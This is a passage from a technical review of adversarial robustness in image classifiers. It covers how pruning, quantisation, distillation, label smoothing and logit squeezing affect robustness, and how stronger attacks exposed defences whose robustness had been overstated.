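|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 45% | 98.20% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| Fully connected | 76% | 98.27% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| Fully connected | 95% | 97.96% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| Convolutional | 51% | 99.11% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
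| Convolutional | 97.5% | 99.19% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| Convolutional | 99.6% | 99.10% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how far a network can safely be pruned, because it barely changes while robustness rises and falls. However, Guo and colleagues did not test any of their networks with PGD, and the robustness gains from moderate sparsity might not hold against that attack.

Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed the conflicting studies. Luyu Wang and others found in 2018 that pruned networks did worse than full ones under FGSM, and that neither kind withstood PGD. Jordao and Pedrini, however, reported in 2021 that removing filters or whole layers made networks more robust. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that both studies with positive results retrained their networks after pruning, and that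 neither used PGD. They add that a pruned network can look fragile compared with the large network it came from but robust compared with a small one trained from scratch.

The missing PGD tests are the most serious problem, because weaker tests greatly overstated the robustness of binarised networks. The evidence on retraining is harder to interpret. Jordao and Pedrini retrained with altered copies of the images, which alone could have improved robustness, but they also found that removing a single filter sometimes improved robustness without any retraining. Pavlitska and colleagues found fairly consistent evidence that beyond some level of compression, robustness falls before accuracy does.

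### Why compressible networks can be fragile

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why structured compression can make a network easier to fool. A layer is easy to compress when a few neurons, or a few singular values, account for most of its weight. Those few amplify signals strongly, and an attacker can target them.

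For singular values, they prove that the most a layer can lengthen a change is at most

(1 − r)/(1 − s) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖F

Here h is the width of the layer, and ‖W‖F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The k largest singular values dominate, r is the share of the total that the others hold, and the smallest of the k is (1 − s) times the largest. (Barsbey and colleagues write ε and β for r and s.)

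If a layer has 100 equal singular values and a Frobenius norm of 10, each value is 1, and the layer doesn't enlarge any change to its input. If the norm is the same but only four of the values are nonzero, and those four are equal, each is 5, so a change in the right direction grows fivefold. The formula gives exactly 1 for the first layer but 25 for the second, where the true figure is 5, so it can be far too pessimistic.

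To cover a whole network, they multiply the layers' bounds together and correct for how well the dominant directions of neighbouring layers line up. This gives a Lipschitz constant K for everything before the final layer. For a network with two classes and an l2 attack with budget ε, they then show that

average loss under attack ≤ average clean loss + ε · K · ‖C‖₂

where C holds the final layer's weights. They prove a matching result for l-infinity attacks and networks with a few dominant neurons. These are upper limits on the damage, so a high value does not prove that a network is fragile.

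Barsbey and colleagues' experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained a small MNIST network with a penalty that concentrates its singular values, while holding the Frobenius norm of its hidden layer fixed. Robust accuracy fell sharply as the network became more compressible. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant directions, and the changes they caused inside the network grew relative to the original signals. In another set of small networks, the bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured gap between clean and attacked loss.

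The same decline appeared in an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network and a vision transformer under Auto-PGD, at a quarter of the usual budgets. It also appeared in CLIP, which matches images to text, after fine-tuning that favoured a few dominant neurons. The weakness carried over from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 when only a new final layer was fitted, and it persisted under adversarial training. More compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations. Increasing the overall size of the weights made networks easier to fool one image at a time, but not more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

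These findings need not contradict those of Guo and colleagues, who mostly removed individual weights, whereas the theory concerns whole neurons and singular values. Barsbey and colleagues also found that an ordinary penalty favouring a few neurons shrinks the weights overall, which can improve robustness, but also concentrates them, which reduces robustness and eventually outweighs the benefit. Similar opposing effects might explain why robustness first rises and then falls as pruning continues, though nobody has shown this. The theory does not cover quantisation, and most of the experiments test networks before any pruning, comparing those that are easy to compress with those that are not.

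## Can a network be both small and robust?

Developers can remove most of a network's weights and keep most of its robustness if they train a large network, then keep training it on adversarial images while they shrink it. How much robustness the network loses depends on the task, the degree of compression and whether developers remove individual weights or whole filters.

### Why size and robustness conflict

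Adversarial training needs a large network because the network has to learn a complicated decision boundary. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Pruning* that such a boundary becomes harder to maintain as the network loses weights.

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, used the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for a full 16-layer VGG network and for compact networks with 10%, 5% and 1% as many connections. Robust accuracy at 8/255, under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, was 51.9% for the full network and 45.6%, 42.3% and 24.6% for the compact ones. Clean accuracy fell from 82.7% for the full network to 34.4% for the smallest. Robustness doesn't depend on size alone, since a WideResNet with fewer weights than the full VGG network reached 57.2% robust accuracy with the same training.

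Networks seem to need the extra capacity mainly during training. When Sehwag and colleagues trained the full VGG network first and then removed 99% of its weights, it had 41.7% robust accuracy, 17 points more than the equally small network trained from scratch. Pavlitska and colleagues describe a similar 2019 result by Ye and others.

Sehwag and colleagues also removed half the weights from a VGG network trained only on clean images, without changing the rest. They chose which weights to keep according to the loss on attacked images, and this raised robust accuracy from 0% to 43.5%. Choosing weights can evidently provide much of the robustness that adversarial training does.

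### Pruning by adversarial loss

Instead of deleting the smallest weights, HYDRA, Sehwag and colleagues' method, learns which weights matter under attack.

1. Adversarially train the full network.
2. Give every weight an importance score, which starts in proportion to the weight itself.
3. Freeze the weights. For each batch of attacked images, run the network with only the highest-scoring weights, then adjust all the scores to reduce the loss. A weight that drops out can return later.
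4. After 20 epochs, delete the low-scoring weights and adversarially train the others for 100 more.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for the VGG network, under the same PGD attack as before.

| Weights removed | Compact network from scratch | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7% / 45.6% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 80.5% / 49.5% |
| 95% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 78.9% / 48.7% |
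| 99% | 34.4% / 24.6% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

HYDRA beats simply deleting the smallest weights by under two points of robust accuracy when 90% of weights are pruned, and by almost eight at 99%. This advantage depends on the starting scores, because with random ones, robust accuracy at 90% pruning was only about 45%, worse than deleting the smallest weights. HYDRA therefore works best as a correction to ordinary pruning. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the results, because stronger attacks, including some that don't use gradients, affected the pruned and full networks similarly.

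### Building the size limit into training

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, prune the network during adversarial training rather than in a separate step. Their method, ATMC, solves the min-max problem of adversarial training under two constraints: the network may have at most k nonzero weights, and the nonzero weights in each matrix may take at most 2ᵇ different values, where b is the number of bits per weight. They also write each layer's matrix as W = UV + C, where U, V and C are all sparse, so that a layer can combine pruning with a compact factorisation.

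It is difficult to limit the number of nonzero weights and the number of distinct values at once, so ATMC keeps two copies of the weights. In each iteration, it attacks a batch of images with PGD, takes a gradient step on one copy and keeps only that copy's k largest entries. It then updates the other copy by sorting the weights into 2ᵇ groups, plus one for zero, and replacing each weight with its group's average. A penalty pulls the two copies together.

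On CIFAR-10, a 34-layer network with 0.5% of its weights left had 75.7% clean accuracy and 48.8% robust accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255. With 0.1% left, clean accuracy was 56.8% and robust accuracy was 36.1%. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered each figure by less than a percentage point. Pruning an adversarially trained network and then retraining it resulted in robust accuracy two to three points lower at the same sizes.

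These figures look better than HYDRA's, but they come from a different network and a much weaker attack, which uses seven steps, as in training. Gui and colleagues calculate that keeping 0.5% of the weights at 8 bits each makes the network 800 times smaller, but they leave out the space needed to record where the remaining weights are. If the positions are random, recording them takes about nine more bits per remaining weight, which brings the true ratio below 400.

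### Adversarial fine-tuning after compression

A faster option is to train on clean images, compress the network and only then train on adversarial images. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, used three epochs of adversarial training for the last step. An 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with half its filters removed reached 82.6% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 85.8% and 57.9% for the full network adversarially trained from the start. They estimate that fine-tuning a compressed CIFAR-10 network takes about 10 minutes, compared with 118 for full adversarial training.

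The comparison needs a stronger attack and a better baseline. Rice and colleagues reached only 53.3% with the same architecture and much longer training, so the PGD figures are suspiciously high. Thorsteinsson and colleagues also tested a WideResNet with two attacks from AutoAttack. The 8-bit version scored 20.8% after fine-tuning, and the fully trained baseline scored 20.0%. Both scores are less than half of what a well-trained 18-layer network scores under the complete AutoAttack, so fine-tuning matched full training only where the baseline was poorly trained.

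Their results on ordinary fine-tuning are more useful. Removing half the filters of the adversarially trained 18-layer network left it with 35.3% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning the pruned network on clean images raised its clean accuracy from 75.0% to 89.3% but cut its robust accuracy to 3.3%, while fine-tuning on attacked images restored robust accuracy to 57.1%. Rounding the weights of the robust network to 8 bits did no measurable harm, but ordinary fine-tuning afterwards reduced its robust accuracy to 4.0%. These differences are too large for a weak attack to explain. A developer who compresses a robust network and then fine-tunes it on clean images will probably lose nearly all its robustness.

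### Learning from a robust teacher

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the class probabilities given by a larger one (the teacher). *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) adapts this to attacked images. The developer attacks each training image using the student's gradients, then trains the student to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean original. Students trained this way were more robust than students trained from the same teacher by ordinary distillation. One robust teacher can also train many students, which takes less time than developing each small network separately.

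The teacher must be robust. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) compared three sources of soft labels for an 18-layer student: a robust teacher, an ordinary teacher and label smoothing. Robustness fell sharply with label smoothing and even further with the ordinary teacher, probably because a network trained only on clean images estimates class probabilities poorly for attacked ones. *DARD* (2025) uses the robust teacher's probabilities for both attacked and clean images.

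A student network can have any compact architecture, so it runs fast on ordinary hardware, unlike a network with scattered zeros. Developers can also combine distillation with pruning. One method reviewed by Piras and colleagues prunes a robust network, then uses the original as the teacher while fine-tuning the pruned one.

### How much do specialised pruning methods add?

Piras and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers and found 26 methods for pruning a network while preserving its robustness. Fifteen prune after training, six before the main training run and five during it. Whether a method pruned in one go or in several rounds made little difference in the studies that compared the two.

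The original tests were uneven. Developers had tested only about ten of the methods against AutoAttack, partly because some predate it, and had tested three against PGD with fewer than ten steps. Only HYDRA's developers had reported results at several budgets. Piras and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that tests the available pruned networks under the same conditions with stronger attacks.

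Barsbey and colleagues cite this benchmark and an earlier study as evidence that specialised methods are only marginally better than pruning by weight size. HYDRA's own figures support this at 90% compression but not at 99%. For moderate compression, deleting the smallest weights and retraining on attacked images is probably good enough.

Barsbey and colleagues also made two simple changes to plain filter pruning, both of which raised the clean and robust accuracy of pruned networks. They pruned every layer by the same share of its total filter size, rather than by the same fraction of its filters. During training, they also penalised large differences in size among the biggest filters; their theory links such differences to fragility.

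### Guarantees that survive compression

A certificate for a full network doesn't cover its compressed copy, because the copy computes a different function. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, address this with CACTUS, a method that trains the full network and a pruned copy together. For each batch, it prunes between 25% and 75% of the weights, computes the loss for both versions and updates the weights they share. Part of the loss comes from bounds on how much the logits can change when pixels vary within small intervals around an attacked image.

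Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantisation CACTUS trains the network against the most harmful small change to its weights. Rounding to multiples of q moves each weight by at most q/2, so if the loss stays low under every change up to that size, it also stays low after rounding. In practice, training only approximates the worst change.

Xu and Singh compared CACTUS with SABR, a certified training method that does not account for compression, on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier proved that the network predicts the correct label under every such perturbation.

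| Compression | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% / 35.1% | 52.0% / 34.8% |
| 70%, single weights | 50.0% / 31.7% | 51.9% / 32.5% |
| 70%, whole structures | 46.2% / 22.4% | 50.8% / 30.4% |
| 99% | 15.2% / 5.7% | 19.9% / 8.5% |
| 8-bit weights | 42.2% / 1.1% | 49.4% / 28.8% |

The bottom row uses a version of CACTUS trained for quantisation, which had 32.7% certified accuracy before rounding. At 70% pruning of single weights, CACTUS leads by 0.7 points in certified accuracy, which is less than the usual variation between runs. Its lead with structured pruning is much more convincing.

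The 8-bit comparison is hard to believe because storing the SABR network's weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which normally changes each weight by less than 0.1%, supposedly cut its certified accuracy from 35.1% to 12.1%. That suggests a problem with the baseline or the conversion. For pruning, CACTUS also lengthened training from 296 to 416 minutes.

### Hardware faults

Small networks often run on cheap or experimental chips, where a defect can leave a weight stuck at zero. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, simulated such defects in a small MNIST network. They adversarially trained it, removed up to 80% of its weights, retrained it and then randomly set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero.

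When no weights had failed, pruning had little effect, and accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3 stayed between 89.6% and 92.3%. The adversarially trained network tolerated faults less well than an ordinary one, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights had failed. With 40% failed, its average clean accuracy was 70% without pruning, 94% with 40% of weights pruned and 72% with 80% pruned. With 80% failed, every version's accuracy was close to chance.

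Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning did not clearly increase sensitivity to faults. However, they ran each test only five times, and the standard deviation for the unpruned network at 40% faults was 31 points, so the tests could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. A weight stuck at zero is equivalent to one pruned at random without retraining. Deliberate pruning, by contrast, removed 80% of the weights almost without loss, which shows how much depends on choosing the right weights and retraining the rest.

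### What compression costs

Sehwag and colleagues' tests on a WideResNet and on ImageNet are the best guide to what a developer can expect to lose by pruning. They used adversarial training and HYDRA pruning on all the networks and attacked them with PGD.

| Network | Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet, 8/255 | None | 85.6% | 57.2% |
| | 90% | 83.7% | 55.2% |
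| | 99% | 75.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, 4/255 | None | 60.2% | 32.0% |
| | 95% | 47.1% | 21.4% |
| | 99% | 31.5% | 13.0% |

On CIFAR-10, removing 90% of the weights lowers clean and robust accuracy by about two points each, while removing 99% lowers each by about ten points. The losses are much larger on ImageNet, where removing 95% of the weights reduces robust accuracy by a third and removing 99% reduces it by more than half.

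Starting with a larger network helps. When Sehwag and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from a CIFAR-10 WideResNet widened by a factor of 2.5, it lost only 0.3 points of robust accuracy. Although the wider network starts with roughly six times as many weights, its pruned version is smaller than the unpruned narrower network.

Rounding to 8 bits usually reduces accuracy less than other ways of shrinking a network. It lowered the clean and robust accuracy of HYDRA's pruned networks by less than half a percentage point, even with 99% of the weights removed. Removing whole filters can reduce robustness much more than removing individual weights. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters of the VGG network, its robust accuracy fell from about 51% to 38.0%, a bigger loss than from removing 99% of its individual weights.

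## Do softened labels make a network robust on their own?

Softened labels give a network little or no robustness on their own. They can make standard attacks fail, which has twice led researchers to report robust networks that stronger attacks then broke. This happened first with defensive distillation, in 2015, and then with label smoothing, a substitute that requires less computation.

### Defensive distillation

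Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation to make networks more robust rather than smaller, so the teacher and the student are the same size. Their method relies on temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

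Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network on these soft labels, again at the high temperature.
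4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues argued that soft labels would discourage overconfidence because they show which classes resemble each other. They also calculated that, if the logits stay the same, raising the temperature T makes the probabilities less sensitive to changes in the image. They expected the weights to keep this low sensitivity after T was set back to 1.

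At T = 100, distillation reduced the success rate of an attack that makes large changes to at most 112 input values and aims for a chosen wrong class. The rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation also made the gradients extremely small. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with eight images for the undistilled network.

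### How the gradients vanished

Such tiny gradients are a warning sign, and they result from how training scales the logits. During training at T = 100, each logit is divided by 100 before the softmax. Suppose the network learns to make the correct class's scaled logit 5 higher than that of each of the nine other classes, which gives the correct class a probability of about 94%. The gap between the unscaled logits is then 500.

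At T = 1, the softmax function receives the full gap of 500, so each incorrect class has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the probability of each incorrect class as 0 and that of the correct class as 1, which makes the cross-entropy gradient exactly zero.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that distillation had enlarged the logits. The absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Dividing the logits by T restored the gradients. With this fix and two smaller changes, the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used made the distilled network assign the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. The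 same attack, which Carlini and Wagner had tuned for distilled networks, succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels on average.

Carlini and Wagner then introduced stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), including the one now known as the Carlini–Wagner attack. These succeeded against distilled networks on every image tested, whether the change was measured by the number of altered pixels, the l2 norm or the l-infinity norm.

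Distillation somewhat increased the size of the change an attacker needed to make. The average l2 change needed to reach a random wrong class rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, which seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10. But reaching the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10 took an average change of only 0.36, still within the customary budget of 0.5. On MNIST, they also found no relationship between the temperature and the size of the change needed (correlation −0.05), although higher temperatures made the older attack fail more often.

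Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM, and it apparently did so even after the attacker divided the logits by T. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. This result matters little in practice, since other attacks succeed. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

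### The gap that label smoothing aims for

Defensive distillation requires training two networks. Shafahi and colleagues credit Warde-Farley and Goodfellow with showing in 2016 that label smoothing could serve as an inexpensive replacement. It softens every label in the same way, without a first network:

target for class k = (1 − α) · yₖ + α/K

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, K is the number of classes, and α is the smoothing factor.

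The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these targets. Under softmax, the ratio of two classes' probabilities is e raised to the power of their logit gap, so the gap that label smoothing aims for is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the targets:

target gap = ln( (1 − α + α/K) / (α/K) )

With ten classes and α = 0.1, this gap is ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. With α = 0.9, it is ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75. With ordinary labels the ratio is infinite, so widening the gap always lowers the training loss.

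Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, reach the same conclusion by rewriting the loss. Smoothing adds α/K times the sum of the logit gaps to the ordinary loss, so one part of the loss widens the gaps and the other narrows them. They also measured the approximate range of the logits in trained CIFAR-10 networks, and its width was close to the target gap:

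| Smoothing factor | Target, correct class | Target, each other class | Target gap | Width of measured logit range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | No limit | 20 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 1% | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 9% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Distillation at T = 100 makes the logits very large at test time, which causes the rounding problem. Label smoothing avoids this problem because it makes the logits small, but that doesn't make it a defence.

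### Why a small gap is not enough

Suppose a network has a logit gap of 4.5 and a gradient gap of 90 on some image, so the smallest successful budget is about 0.05. Dividing every logit by 6 changes none of the network's decisions. It reduces the logit gap to 0.75, the target for α = 0.9, but it also reduces the gradient gap to 15, so the smallest successful budget is still about 0.05.

Label smoothing would improve robustness only if it shrank the gradient gap by a larger factor than the logit gap, which in this example means to below 15. Shrinking the gradient gap to 7.5 would double the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds.

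In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) overlook this condition in part of their argument. Their formula for the smallest successful budget has 1 in the numerator where the logit gap should be. They conclude that smoothing helps because it shrinks the gradient gap, but the formula omits the logit gap, which smoothing is designed to reduce.

They also tested several versions of smoothing, including one that moves the removed probability to the class with the lowest logit and another that moves it to the closest competing class. Every version beat ordinary training under FGSM, an iterated form of FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. But they acknowledge in a footnote that they ran too few iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack on two setups, including an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, and that more iterations would have broken those models. They did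 not compare that network with an adversarially trained one because adversarial training took too long.

*DeepTrust* (2025) reports a similar result for Android malware detectors trained on a mixture of the true labels and another classifier's predictions. Giving those predictions a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 improved robustness to the tested attack, while larger weights reduced it. This method is closer to distillation than to uniform smoothing, and the improvement could depend on the attack.

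### Imitating adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues made the most careful case for label smoothing. They first measured how adversarial training changes the two parts of the ratio, the logit gap and the gradient gap. Both gaps shrank on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the gradient gap shrank much more, so the smallest budget that lets an attack succeed increased. The logits became smaller, especially when the training attack was strong. On MNIST, the gradients of different classes also pointed in slightly more similar directions.

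Confident mistakes increase the loss sharply, so a network that misclassifies some attacked images can reduce its average loss by being less confident. This would explain the smaller logit gap. Shafahi and colleagues wondered whether the effect might also work in reverse, so that forcing the logit gap to be small would shrink the gradients.

Neither label smoothing nor logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, worked on its own. On MNIST, smoothing shrank the gradient gap, but it shrank the logit gap so much that robustness fell slightly. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 0% at each of the three smoothing factors tested without noise (0.2, 0.75 and 0.95).

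Adding Gaussian noise to the training images changed the results dramatically. The table gives accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the transferred attacks come from an ordinarily trained network.

| Training | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 11.75% | 89.71% |
| Smoothing (0.2) only | 0.00% | 29.33% |
| Smoothing (0.2) and noise | 76.81% | 89.50% |
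| Squeezing only | 0.00% | 24.52% |
| Squeezing and noise | 79.13% | 89.47% |
| Adversarial training | 93.20% | 96.81% |

Shafahi and colleagues suggest that label smoothing and logit squeezing control the gradients only at the training images, while adversarial examples lie near those images. Adding noise would extend this control to the surrounding region. In their measurements, smoothing with noise shrank and aligned the gradients, and squeezing with noise also widened the logit gap.

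### Did smoothing match adversarial training?

Shafahi and colleagues reported that these methods could match or beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with much less computation. In many of their runs, they trained a WideResNet for 160,000 iterations. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training took 80,000 iterations, but each included a seven-step attack, so the total computation was equivalent to about 640,000 ordinary iterations.

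They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD at 8/255, using either the cross-entropy loss or one based on the logit gap. The noise levels below are standard deviations on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (0.95), noise 30 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Smoothing (0.8), noise 30, longer training | 90.23% | 43.51% | 42.96% |
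| Smoothing (0.95), noise 40, longer training | 86.12% | 46.82% | 19.27% |
| Squeezing, noise 30 | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

The claim overstates how well label smoothing works. An attacker can choose either loss, so the lower of the two figures is the better measure of robustness. Among the smoothed networks tested, the one in the second row has the highest such figure, 42.96%, about three points below adversarial training. In the third row, changing the loss lowers the network's figure by more than 27 points, which suggests that the cross-entropy attack missed many adversarial examples.

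Logit squeezing beats adversarial training in this table, but not under a longer attack. When Shafahi and colleagues increased the PGD steps from 20 to 1,000, the squeezed network's accuracy fell from 49.73% to 40.94%. They acknowledge that it is then less robust than the adversarially trained network, which still scores 44.04% under the stronger AutoAttack. They stress logit squeezing's other advantages, such as faster training and clean accuracy that is three points higher.

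They also tested for gradient masking and concluded there was none. The loss around eight test images looked smooth, restarting the attack up to nine times lowered accuracy by less than three points, and an attack with no effective limit on its changes to the image reduced accuracy to zero. The last test is not very reassuring, because at a budget of 50/255, six times the usual one, a 30-step attack still left 14% accuracy, which suggests that adversarial examples were hard for PGD to find.

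On CIFAR-100, squeezing scored 26.0% under 200-step PGD, compared with 16.5% for adversarial training. But the adversarial training was a weak baseline because it used attacks of only two steps.

### Stronger attacks on squeezed networks

In Shafahi and colleagues' tests, an MNIST network with a squeezing weight of 0.5 and noise of 0.5 scored 72.44%. Mosbach and colleagues cut the accuracy of a network with the same nominal settings from 70.6% to 5.0%.

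Mosbach and colleagues needed 10,000 random restarts because, for some images, only a few starting points led to an adversarial example. The network kept 54.1% accuracy under the gradient-free SPSA attack, probably because a bumpy loss surface makes estimated gradients misleading too.

The drop to 5.0% makes the high MNIST scores for squeezing with noise hard to believe. It is weaker evidence about the CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues trained. Mosbach and colleagues also broke a squeezed CIFAR-10 network, but they used less noise and a much smaller squeezing weight, and attacked it at twice the usual budget.

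### Logit pairing

Logit squeezing grew out of logit pairing, which *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) presents in two versions. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits for a clean image and its attacked copy. Clean logit pairing does the same for two random clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Kannan and colleagues included the clean version only for comparison, and its high scores surprised them. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried penalising the size of the logits directly.

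Clean pairing did no better than squeezing under stronger attacks. Mosbach and colleagues' attacks reduced its accuracy from 62.4% to 4.1% on MNIST and to zero on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial pairing needs attacked images during training, so it is related to adversarial training and does not replace it. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at 16/255 against attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without pairing. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced the accuracy of such a network to 0.6% with the same kind of attack. According to Mosbach and colleagues, that network had not been trained on the mixture of clean and attacked images that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended.

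In Mosbach and colleagues' tests, adversarial pairing still worked on the smaller datasets. A paired MNIST network scored 88.9% under their strongest attack, about a point above adversarial training. A paired CIFAR-10 network scored 10.7% at 16/255, while the best network trained adversarially without pairing scored 7.3%. They caution that the gain might come from a distorted loss surface. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that adversarial pairing works partly by restraining the logits. This is plausible because shrinking all the logits also shrinks the differences between them.

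### From 75% to 0.15%

Fu and colleagues tested label smoothing without added noise. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing factor of 0.9, which gave the best results under PGD. They compared it with an adversarially trained network at a perturbation size of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 94.74% for the label-smoothed network and 86.83% for the adversarially trained one.

| Attack | Smoothed | Adversarially trained |
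|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| 10-step PGD | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| 20-step PGD | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| 20-step PGD, logit-gap loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| 20-step PGD, varied target classes, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| 20-step PGD, diversified starts, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |

The smoothed network seems far more robust in the top four rows, but the last attack fools it on almost every image. That attack starts each attempt from a point chosen to give very different logits, rather than from a random one. It also uses 20 restarts, so the better starting points may not explain all of its success. But the attack with 18 restarts from random points left the network with 25% accuracy, so the choice of starting point clearly mattered.

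Even the standard attacks gave reason to doubt the smoothed network's apparent robustness. Its accuracy rose by almost 11 points when the attack used 20 shorter steps instead of ten, although a longer attack should normally be at least as effective. The Carlini–Wagner attack was also unusually sensitive to its starting point. With an l2 budget of 140/255 (about 0.55), the smoothed network's accuracy was 37.83% when the attack started from the original image and 8.49% when it started from a completely black one. For the adversarially trained network, the two figures were 43.14% and 42.12%.

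### Why the first attacks failed

Vanishing gradients cannot explain these failures. At a smoothing factor of 0.9, the network gives the correct class a probability of only about 19%, so the cross-entropy gradient does not round to zero. Switching to the logit-gap loss, which largely solves the vanishing-gradient problem for distilled networks, lowered the smoothed network's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

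The shape of the loss around each image is a better explanation. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.75 on an image, and an attacker can move the image left or right. To the left, the lead falls to 0.6 and levels off. To the right, it first rises to 0.8 and then drops below zero within the budget. PGD follows the slope to the left and gets stuck there. An attacker who starts far enough to the right, or takes a long enough first step in that direction, finds the adversarial example.

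Several results are consistent with this. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around images for squeezed and paired networks and found many local peaks. Fu and colleagues designed their own attack and found that taking more and longer steps kept lowering the smoothed network's accuracy, while the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks changed much less. Auto-PGD, which begins with steps of twice the budget, also did far better than ordinary PGD.

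*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) offers a related explanation. The logit-gap loss has two parts, the correct class's logit and its closest rival's. If the gradient of one part is much larger, it can steer the attack in a poor direction even though neither gradient has vanished. The paper identifies label smoothing as a major cause of this imbalance. It also presents an attack designed to exploit the imbalance, which lowered the measured robustness of six of 17 adversarially trained defences by more than two points compared with the best existing single attack.

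Fu and colleagues think imbalance is too simple an explanation, but they don't know why smoothing has this effect. Perhaps smoothing ties the logits to fixed values at the training images without controlling how they change nearby. That would also explain why adding noise to the training images changed the results so much.

### Transfer attacks

An attacker can avoid the misleading loss surface by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled MNIST networks this way. They looked for examples that the ordinary network misclassified by a wide margin, because these transfer more reliably. When the ordinary network's logit for the wrong class was 40 higher than for any other class, practically all the examples also fooled the distilled network. A margin of about 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks, so distillation made transfer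 slightly harder but did not prevent it.

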